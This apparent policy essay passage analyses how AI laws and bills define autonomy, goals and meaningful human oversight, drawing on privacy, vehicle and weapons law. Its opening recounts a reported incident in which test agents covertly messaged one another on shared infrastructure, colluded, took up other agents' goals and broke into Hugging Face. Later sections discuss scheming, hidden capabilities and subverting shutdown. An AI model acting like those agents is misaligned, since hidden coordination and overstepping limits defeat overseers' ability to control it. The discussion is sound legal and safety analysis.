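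OpenAI published a fuller account on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to leave messages for one another on shared infrastructure. They began to divide up the work, and some adopted goals from other agents' messages or pursued whatever might help the group instead of their own tasks. Others noticed and refused to take part. The agents also got in one another's way, and OpenAI says the group was not "a perfectly coherent intelligence".

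A rule would have given different results depending on whether it applied to models, products, single test runs or operators. An assessment of the model could have found dangerous hacking ability, but a duty that began at public release would never have applied to the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI didn't intend to release. A rule for products would not have applied either, because there was no product. An inspector who examined one test run would have found an agent with a narrow task, no permitted internet access and no other agents working with it. Only a rule that applied to the operator would have covered all the agents together, and the inspector would still have had to include a shared software service that few people would consider part of an AI system.

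Drawing the boundary by causal effect identifies the right unit here, but mostly in hindsight, because the agents created the connections themselves after the tests had begun. A diagram drawn beforehand would not have included them. An OpenAI team noticed some of the messages in late May. According to the company, the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know of the message board or understand how significant the communication was. As with the two-lever mice, an inspector needs to watch for channels between systems that are supposed to be separate.

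The incident also suggests that autonomy would be the easier criterion to apply to a group like this. No person directed the intrusion, but lawyers could dispute whether a group of agents that disagreed with one another had a goal. The deployment mattered as well as the model. In a test designed afterwards, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual scaffold and instructions. These are the company's own findings, although METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published a separate investigation.

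### Harm in combination with other software

Some legislation mentions composed systems in a clause that limits what counts as a catastrophic risk. California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful general-purpose models, excludes harm that such a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm", according to the text reproduced by CounselStack. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has nearly identical wording. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as a bill in committee, introduced on 23 July. The clause also appears in legislative texts from the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly.

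The clause excludes only cases where the model made no material contribution, so it is not a loophole for every agent, even though an agent is by definition a model combined with other software. Suppose a faulty valve controller causes an explosion at a chemical plant, and a language model's only role was to write the maintenance report. The clause protects the model's developer, which seems fair. In the server pipeline, the planner chose every step, so its developer could hardly rely on the clause if those steps caused a disaster.

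The clause may add very little to the FRONTIER Act. The bill's main definition of catastrophic risk already requires that the developer's handling of the model "will materially contribute" to the deaths or damage. A summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) leaves out the reference to other software and excludes harm to which the model did not materially contribute. The bill also counts making a model available for combination with other software as deploying it, so a developer can't easily claim it had no reason to think about scaffolds.

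The word "materially" is difficult to interpret, and the bill's list of definitions doesn't explain it. Suppose five agents, each built on a different developer's model, vote on whether to send a dangerous command that needs three votes, and all five vote yes. The command would still have gone out if any one of the models had been missing, so each developer could say that its own model made no difference. In similar cases, such as when two fires merge and burn down a house, courts have asked whether each was a substantial factor in the damage. A court could treat the five models the same way, but developers need to know before the harm happens which combinations they have to plan for.

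Evidence from teams of models makes the "materially contribute" clause harder to apply. In the sepsis experiment, a coding agent that finished its module correctly and ignored the rest contributed to the harm mainly by what it didn't do. A developer who tested that agent alone would have seen nothing wrong. If the clause covers such omissions, developers would have to test their models in teams. Otherwise, it could excuse the makers of every part of a dangerous system.

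Both SB 53 and the bill also start from a "frontier model", which the bill defines by training compute. If no component of the server pipeline, including the planner, used a model above that threshold, the question of material contribution would not arise, and the pipeline would fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk however long it ran and whatever it did.

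## Older laws that depend on whether a human decides

Before anyone sold an AI agent, lawmakers had to define independence from humans for automated decisions about individuals, self-driving vehicles and weapons. In all three fields, they also had to deal with people who are only nominally involved, like the coding agent's owner who clicks "approve" without reading.

### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

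Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a loan is the usual example. An organisation can still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

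Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidance that Europe's data protection authorities first adopted in 2017, a token human gesture doesn't exempt a decision. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If a lender's program rejects 300 applications a day and an employee merely presses "confirm" on each one, Article 22 still applies, even though a human took part. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reasoned similarly about Uber, finding that its staff had contributed little more than a symbolic act to decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts.

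The SCHUFA case (C-634/21), which the EU Court of Justice decided on 7 December 2023, was less clear-cut. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. Without this ruling, SCHUFA would have had no duty under Article 22 to explain the score to the applicant, and the bank couldn't have explained it because it hadn't calculated it.

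SCHUFA moved the test from whether a person was present to how much the output determined the result. It also put a duty on the supplier, which helps with composed systems such as the server pipeline, where each vendor can say the decision happened elsewhere. But the court gave no figure for "strongly", and whether the test is met depends on what lenders do with the score. A credit agency can at least ask them, since they all use the score for much the same purpose, but the developer of a general-purpose model has no practical way to ask every customer how closely they follow its output.

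The UK rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone). The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but a minister can make regulations about which cases qualify. Whether a decision is solely automated matters less than it did before, because the Act also lets organisations make most such decisions if they provide safeguards. The stricter limits apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

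California's privacy regulator wrote a fuller definition. Its rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those on jobs, housing and loans. Businesses must comply from January 2027. A business falls outside the rules only if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft would also have covered technology that was a key factor in a human's decision. The regulator dropped that part, so a lender in California can probably rely heavily on a score and stay outside the rules if its reviewer meets all three conditions.

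### When the driver stops driving

The best-known scale for vehicles comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Each level divides the driving task differently between the driver and the system.

| SAE level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over when something fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | System does one of the two | Driver | Driver |
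| 2 | System does both | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System | System | Driver, when asked |
| 4 | System | System | System |
| 5 | System | System | System, on any road a person could drive |

At levels 3 and 4 the system works only under stated conditions, such as on motorways in dry weather.

The legally important step is from level 2 to level 3. A level 2 driver has taken their hands and feet off the controls but still has to watch the road and can brake to prevent a crash. From level 3, the system does the whole driving task, including the watching, and the driver may look away. Blaming the driver for missing a pedestrian would then be unfair, and it wouldn't make the next journey safer, because only the company behind the software can change how the car drives.

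People are bad at the monitoring that level 2 requires of them. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators also blamed the driver, but they criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about complacency, a well-known effect of watching a machine that nearly always works.

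The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a single test instead of the SAE scale. A vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving. The government may authorise a vehicle only if it can do this legally and safely, and the safety standard must be at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. A named company, the authorised self-driving entity, answers to the regulator for how each authorised vehicle drives.

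When a car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge" and commits no offence through the way it drives. That person must still keep the car insured, and must take the wheel if the car signals them to and gives enough warning. If nobody in the vehicle is in charge, a licensed operator takes on those duties. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

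Under the 2024 Act, the company and the regulator use authorisation to settle beforehand which feature may drive and in what conditions, and the law attaches duties to that combination. The duties are therefore known in advance, which is hard to achieve for AI agents because their developers may not know which duties apply.

### An autonomy scale for liability

In *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, Smakman and colleagues apply the vehicle approach to AI agents. They want courts to use five levels of autonomy when deciding who should compensate the victim of an agent's mistake. The levels depend on how general the agent's tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and what outside tools and environments it can reach. As the user loses control, liability would shift to the developers, including whoever built the model and whoever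 wrote the scaffold. A victim could hold them jointly responsible without having to work out which of them made the error.

The brief is inconsistent about where responsibility begins to shift away from the user. Its summary says level 3, but its main text leaves responsibility with the user at levels 1 to 3. Many disputes would probably fall at level 3, so a court would need this settled. For level 5, the brief suggests that strict liability might be suitable, which would make developers pay even if they had taken reasonable care.

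Smakman and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Cars operate in a fairly bounded domain. No authority approves AI agents before use, so users have to take more care in choosing one. When the brief appeared, self-driving cars were not yet in use on British roads, and there was little evidence that the liability rules worked. They also see a moral hazard, because if less control always meant less liability, a user could pick the most autonomous agent available and expect someone else to pay for any damage.

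An employee at the billing firm who ticks "don't ask again" gives up control, and if the scale were applied mechanically, that one click would shift the liability to the developer. Interface therefore wants users to remain responsible for choosing to deploy an agent, and developers for its safeguards.

The brief predicts that the scale will encourage good design, because developers would avoid level 5 by requiring users to approve actions such as payments. But developers could easily do that by adding prompts that they know users will click through. The agent would then nominally be at a lower level, and the user would be liable. A court would have to decide whether the approval was meaningful, as courts already do under Article 22.

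### Selecting and engaging targets

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" with no further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Because the definition covers only selecting and engaging targets, a drone that flies itself to the battlefield isn't an autonomous weapon if a person picks the target.

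The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons mainly requires that a weapon's design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". When the Pentagon released the 2023 version, department official Michael Horowitz told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive sets requirements and does not prohibit any particular weapon.

Critics have attacked that phrase for years. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the update missed a chance to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 text. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), US diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment varies with the situation. Many others prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". British doctrine, as quoted in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, uses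 that phrase but adds that control comes through "context-appropriate human involvement", which reintroduces much of the vagueness.

The choice between "judgment" and "control" matters when the human decides well before the system acts. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from around 1990, finds enemy radars and attacks them by itself. A commander who launches one after checking that only enemy radars are operating in the area has exercised judgment, but it is much less clear that anyone controls the strike an hour later. The same question applies to the overnight billing agent, since the employee used judgment at six in the evening but was at home when the agent acted.

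Just Security also describes weapons that can do more than their users allow. The maker of the Altius drone markets it as having a human "on the loop", who supervises and can step in. In practice, an operator must approve each attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. The article concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on the choice to let it act alone, as with the coding assistant.

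Even the category of "specific target groups" can be hard to apply. In one of the article's examples, a commander sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It isn't clear whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks, or whether the commander's original choice still covers those attacks.

Several Senate bills in June 2026 tried to write the distinction into statute. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would ban the Pentagon from developing, buying or using autonomous weapons, as the directive defines them. Exceptions include intercepting surface-to-air missiles and supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden attacks. The supervised systems could fire only at objects such as missiles and vehicles, not at people.

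Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) changes the definition to a weapon that can "identify, select, or engage" targets alone. Because of the "or", a weapon that only identifies tanks and leaves selecting and engaging them to a person would count as autonomous, although the bill's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon also includes identifying targets. The overlap does little harm in this bill because its design rules apply to both kinds, but the same wording would have greatly widened the ban in Gillibrand's bill. Schiff's bill also clarifies that a general class of targets, such as a model of tank, is not a specific target group.

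The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its own version on 10 June, as part of the annual defence bill. It keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds detail, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene or stop it, and take manual control if it fails. The system must also keep records of how it selected targets. The draft rules out AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but otherwise urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The added detail improves on the original phrase because an inspector can check most of these features, but checking that a system has a stop button doesn't show whether an operator is ready to use it.

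All these definitions are hard to apply to software that recommends targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system. Otherwise, a rule could classify a missile as semi-autonomous because an officer approved the target, even if the officer had no practical basis for disagreeing with the software. SCHUFA and its bank were in much the same position as the software and the officer.

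### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

The definitions of a real reviewer have converged across privacy and military law.

| Source | Authority | Information | Skill | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidance on Article 22 | Can change the decision | All relevant data | Competence | Not mentioned |
| UK Act of 2025 | Left to regulations or courts | Left to regulations or courts | Left to regulations or courts | Left to regulations or courts |
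| California's rules | Can change the decision | The output and other relevant information | Can interpret the output | Not mentioned |
| Gillibrand's bill | Authority and practical ability to stop the system | Basis for important outputs, where feasible | Training on limits and failures | Not mentioned |

None of them explicitly requires enough time, though a court might read that requirement into words such as "meaningful" or "practical ability". Time is a pressing problem in the military case. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI may propose targets faster than people can check them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

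Even a reviewer who meets every condition in the table may miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a computer's advice instead of checking for oneself. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave people a simulated flight task that involved watching gauges. Some had a computer aid that usually pointed out important events. When the aid failed to flag an event, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for people who had no aid.

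Automation bias affects professionals too. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main set of 40 scans, 12 suggestions were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
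| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group got only 46% of the scans right after a wrong suggestion. If an employee reviewing the billing agent's commands caught dangerous ones at that rate, and the agent proposed two in a night, the employee would stop both only about one time in five ($0.46^2 \approx 0.21$). The true rate could be higher, since a command that erases a table is easier to recognise than a tumour. It could also be lower, because the radiologists saw a wrong suggestion in nearly a third of cases. Dangerous commands would probably be rarer, and people tend to miss rare errors more often.

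Other studies are less discouraging. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed research on automation bias, mostly in medicine, and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%, a much smaller effect. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault. They had their own information from the caller and official records, which an employee looking at a list of commands usually lacks.

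*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by computer, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require meaningful human input. Green concluded from the evidence that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. Green also argues that the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm and then lets agencies and vendors blame the official overseeing it.

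Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and the public could review both. The hotline study suggests that some agencies could meet this standard. Under a rule on AI agents, an operator who wanted credit for human review could plant known errors among the agent's requests and report how many the reviewer caught. This inexpensive test would check whether the reviewer has enough time and attention, as well as formal authority.

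### What carries over to general agents

In all three fields the law deals with a fixed task. A lender grants or refuses a loan, a car completes a journey, and a weapon strikes a target or doesn't. A drafter can therefore identify the moment that needs a human. For cars, the drafter can also borrow a standard from human drivers. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a system's level of autonomy, which is how far it works without a person, from its scope, which is how much it can do. The paper notes that designers often limit the scope so that the system can safely reach a high level of autonomy. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, can work alone because it only has to cross a floor and avoid the furniture.

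General-purpose agents combine a high level of autonomy with a wide scope. The billing agent may take several hundred steps in a night, and nobody can predict which of them will matter. The "careful and competent driver" standard has no equivalent for an agent that edits code, writes to suppliers and reorganises a database in the same session. Authorisation would also be hard to copy, because a regulator can test a car on motorways but can't test an agent on every job its customers might think of.

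The criteria for a real human reviewer apply well to autonomous AI systems, if they also require that the reviewer has enough time. The SCHUFA approach of asking how far an output determined the result also applies well, whether the human is a bank clerk or an employee with an "approve" button. The vehicle laws provide for compensating victims quickly and arguing about fault afterwards, which works even when a system's task isn't fixed.

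The rest can work where a general agent takes a standard action, such as paying an invoice or closing a customer's account. Existing law covers some of these actions. If the overnight agent cut off an individual customer for non-payment, and this affected the customer seriously enough, Article 22 could apply. It probably would not apply if the agent erased the whole customer table by mistake, because the agent would not have made a decision about anyone.

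## Autonomy and goals in AI laws and bills

Most AI laws and bills mention autonomy or goals, but lawmakers have seldom used either as the criterion for which systems a law covers. The terms usually help to define AI, describe the harm the law is meant to prevent, or shape what a covered company has to do.

### Defining AI

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, includes both autonomy and goals in its definition of an AI system. Under Article 3(1), such a system is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its inputs, "for explicit or implicit objectives", how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions.

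The wording comes from the OECD, whose 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives". The OECD changed that phrase in 2023 because a system can learn an objective that nobody wrote down. The EU adopted most of the new version, as did California in SB 53, whose definition of an AI model also mentions the level of autonomy and "explicit or implicit objectives".

Taken literally, "varying levels of autonomy" includes systems with no autonomy at all. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition therefore require at least some independence from human involvement. This excludes only systems under full manual control. Software that needs a person to type in every input still qualifies if it produces the output by itself. Both the billing firm's chat window and the overnight agent are AI systems under this test.

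The guidelines treat an objective as explicit if the developer encodes it directly, for example as a function to minimise. An objective is implicit if an observer can deduce it from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions, which is close to Dennett's test. The guidelines also separate a system's objectives from its "intended purpose". A company might provide an assistant to help one department, while the assistant's objective is to answer questions about a set of documents accurately. The guidelines set no minimum degree of goal-directedness. Almost any program has an objective under some description, as the twitching robot did, so this part of the definition excludes very little.

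The word "infers" does exclude some systems. The Commission reads it as leaving out several kinds of simple software, including programs based on classical rules of thumb. One of its examples is a chess program that searches ahead through possible moves and scores the positions with a formula, without having learned from data. By most of the tests that philosophers and computer scientists have proposed, that program has a goal, at least within the game, but it falls outside the definition because of how it works.

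Two federal bills in the United States use the older wording. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which would require developers of the largest systems to take part in a government testing programme. The bill defines AI as technology that works towards "human-defined objectives". The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, takes its definition from a 2020 statute that uses the same phrase.

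On a strict reading, a system that had developed its own goals would no longer count as AI under either bill. A court would probably avoid that result, since any trained model also has an objective that people gave it. Still, the phrase is an odd choice for S. 2938, which elsewhere lists the pursuit of unintended goals as a danger.

### Defining the harm

Autonomy matters more in the definitions of harm. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

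- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- evade the control of its developer or user;
- act "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

The condition about human oversight leaves a gap. Suppose a criminal uses a model to attack a power grid and causes $2 billion in damage. The criminal picks every target and reads every result before telling the model to continue. The model then has meaningful human oversight, even though the overseer is malicious, and the clause on weapons doesn't include cyber weapons. Unless the model evades someone's control, the attack seems to fall outside SB 53's definition, although the same attack by an unsupervised agent would fall inside it.

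The FRONTIER Act closes most of this gap by adding cyber weapons to the weapons clause, provided that the model's help is not publicly available. The rest of its list is nearly the same.

Neither text defines "meaningful". Under Article 22 of the GDPR, regulators have learned to disregard token human involvement, and a court could likewise disregard the approval of a user who doesn't read the commands. The question may rarely arise before an incident, because a developer has to consider foreseeable uses of its model, and a capable model can be expected to run unsupervised. The condition is more likely to matter afterwards, when a company and a regulator argue about whether a particular disaster belongs in the category.

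New York's RAISE Act originally gave autonomy a larger role. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to report safety incidents, including a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Developers would have had to report such behavior before anyone was hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments brought its definitions close to California's. The law takes effect in January 2027.

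Small differences in wording also affect when a loss of control counts as an incident. Under SB 53, "loss of control" of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act omits that condition. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, so the intrusion would not meet California's test for loss of control. It would probably meet the federal bill's test if the models were above the bill's compute threshold. But the federal bill, like SB 53, doesn't define loss of control, and a developer could argue that it never lost control of a model it was able to switch off.

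S. 2938 does define "loss-of-control" scenarios, but too broadly. Its list includes subverting shutdown and altering safety constraints without permission, along with any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions. That would cover a chatbot that writes 600 words when asked for 500. The bill counts unpredictable behaviour only if it is harmful to humanity, and the same limit would have improved several other items on the list.

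The bill also treats "scheming" as an incident. The term covers deceiving designers or operators by hiding "true capabilities and objectives". A tester can sometimes show that a model hid a capability, for instance if it fails a coding test and then solves the same problems in ordinary use. To show that it hid an objective, the tester would have to know the objective, and current methods for identifying it are not good enough.

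The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the most careful definition of loss of control. Developers can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must always assess four risks from the most capable models: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), hacking, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists ways this might happen, such as deception, power-seeking, self-replication and resistance to having its goals changed. Unlike S. 2938, the Code doesn't count disobedience alone as loss of control. An agent that ignores an instruction but stops when told to is unreliable, but its user still controls it.

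### Shaping the duties

Some laws and bills use autonomy to decide how much a covered company must do. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and the oversight must suit the system's risks, "level of autonomy" and context of use. The people overseeing a system must be able to override or stop it and to remain aware of automation bias. If a lender and a hospital both use high-risk systems, the one whose system acts with less supervision will probably need stronger controls. The Act doesn't specify controls for each level of autonomy, so companies and standards bodies must decide how to apply this principle.

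The Code of Practice is more specific about what signatories must examine, and sorts the sources of risk into capabilities, propensities and affordances. Capabilities include planning over long periods and operating autonomously, propensities include pursuing goals and resisting changes to them, and affordances include access to tools and the level of human oversight. This separates what a model can do alone from what people let it do alone, a distinction that is missing from many statutes and company thresholds. The distinction helps only with models that the Act already covers on other grounds.

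The FRONTIER Act addresses autonomy less directly. Its definition of catastrophic risk mentions unsupervised conduct, and the framework that a developer must publish has to explain how the company tests for any "capability that could pose a catastrophic risk". The developer therefore has to assess what its model could do if nobody were supervising it.

The bill's definition of a "substantial modification" could cover some changes in deployment. It includes a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a new feature, if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. An option to run all night without approval could well be such a feature. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write the criteria. The criteria could explicitly include removing an approval step or giving a model control of a computer.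 But they would bind only the companies that train the largest models. If the billing firm wrote its own scaffold and switched off the approvals, the model's developer would not have made any modification.

S. 2938 contains the fullest description of autonomy and goals in any of these texts, in its definition of "artificial superintelligence". A system has to meet every part of it:

- it can operate autonomously for long periods "in open-ended environments and in pursuit of broad objectives";
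- it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks;
- it could modify or improve its own functions in ways that might plausibly get round human control.

The definition also covers AI that someone could "easily" modify to have all of these traits, which helps cover passive models that a user could run in a loop. It is a reasonable starting point for legislators worried about agents, although the bill doesn't define how long a "long" period is or how easy a modification has to be.

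Developers' duties would depend on how much compute they used, not on whether their systems met the definition. Developers that used enough would have to join the Department of Energy's testing programme, hand over code, training data or weights on request, and pay at least $1 million a day if they refused. The definition, which describes an autonomous, goal-pursuing system, would guide the government's research. The department would study whether AI systems might reach superintelligence and propose ways to prevent or manage it, including nationalisation.

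### What decides coverage

| Text | Status | What decides coverage | Where autonomy or goals appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law | Mainly field of use | Definition of AI, additions to the list of uses, oversight duty |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Law | $10^{25}$ operations, or designation by the Commission | One factor in designation |
| SB 53 | Law | $10^{26}$ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Definition of AI, harm |
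| RAISE Act as amended | Law from January 2027 | Much as in SB 53 | Harm |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill | $10^{26}$ operations, revenue and AI spending | Definition of AI, harm |
| S. 2938 | Senate bill | $10^{26}$ operations | Definition of AI, incidents, superintelligence |

Autonomy comes nearest to deciding coverage in the EU, in three provisions of the AI Act.

Under the Act, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it is among the most capable, and the law presumes this for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that line, using criteria in Annex XIII such as the model's size, training data and number of users. The criterion on benchmarks and evaluations includes the model's "level of autonomy" and the tools it has access to. A small model's unusual ability to work alone could therefore count towards designation, but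 its capabilities or impact must also be equivalent to those of the most capable models. Because Annex XIII lists autonomy under evaluations, the Commission would be assessing what the model can do unaided, which is a measure of capability for the same reason that METR's time horizon is.

The rules on high-risk systems depend mainly on the field of use, such as hiring, education or credit. The Commission can add new uses within those fields, and when it does, it must consider how autonomously the system acts and whether a human can override a decision that may cause harm. These are the right factors, but the Commission considers them for a type of use in general rather than for each firm's own set-up.

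The remaining provision exempts software in a listed field from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. A program that checks whether a teacher has departed from their usual pattern of marking can also qualify, provided it doesn't replace or influence the marks without proper human review. Here the role a person plays does affect coverage. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles individuals, and an agent in an unlisted field is not high-risk under this part of the Act even if nobody supervises it.

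The American texts do not use autonomy to decide who is covered. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer is one that has trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, had revenue above $50 million over the previous three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the same period. Only companies that reach $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending need an assessment by a licensed outside body. These figures come from accounts and training logs, so companies can tell whether they meet the thresholds. A company that makes highly autonomous agents from other developers' models has no such duties, however many agents it sells.

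Those thresholds will also become outdated. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to review its thresholds at least every two years. They are meant to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, accounting for better algorithms, but the Under Secretary could only raise them. Suppose a model today needs $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations, and a new technique lets the next developer reach the same ability with a third of the compute. The new model would need about $0.7 \times 10^{26}$ operations, which is below the threshold, and the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover it.

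S. 2938 is formally more flexible because it would let the Secretary of Energy propose an entirely different definition of an advanced system, based on autonomy or anything else. The new definition would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution that became law, which is about as hard as passing a new statute.

S. 2938 has made little progress. The entry in AGORA's database of AI legislation, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), still listed it as proposed in February 2026, and Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, records no floor debate. The FRONTIER Act went to committee after its introduction in July. Both bills will lapse if they do not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

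### A ban triggered by any one of six characteristics

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) is the exception to coverage by compute. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it on 23 September 2026. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause work on any system trained with $10^{25}$ operations or more until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set rules. After that, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI.

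Sanders argues for the ban on the basis of autonomy. In an interview reported by Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, he asked, "Do we really want to develop a super intelligence" that "could act independently of human control?" The bill, however, defines superintelligence by ability, as a system that outperforms humans in most cognitive domains or tasks, or that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

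Either condition is enough under S. 5493, whereas S. 2938 requires every trait on its list. The bills would therefore treat the Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues propose differently if it surpassed people at most cognitive tasks. It would fall outside S. 2938's definition because it would only answer questions, not operate in pursuit of broad objectives. S. 5493 would make it illegal, although its designers intend it as a safeguard against the agents that worry Sanders.

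The early wording, in Sanders and Casar's summary *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was even broader. It covered any system that could match human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", which models on sale in 2026 arguably do already. The change to "most" narrows the definition, though there is no agreed list of cognitive domains to count.

The most far-reaching part of the bill is a separate ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which it defines as any that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, explains that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one of them, and identifies two. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives three more. Together they cover the ability to:

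- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development;
- get round restrictions to hack into computers;
- help with the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions.

The sixth is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes a statement from Sanders's office that gives this as an example of the dangerous abilities the ban was meant to cover.

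Three of the bill's six criteria relate to autonomy. A system that can automate research can work for long periods without people, and one that can modify itself or subvert a shutdown command may be able to escape their control. But these criteria describe abilities, so the ban would apply even to a supervised system that asked permission before every step. None of the six mentions goals. The bill therefore uses a capability criterion, although its sponsors defend it with an argument about independence.

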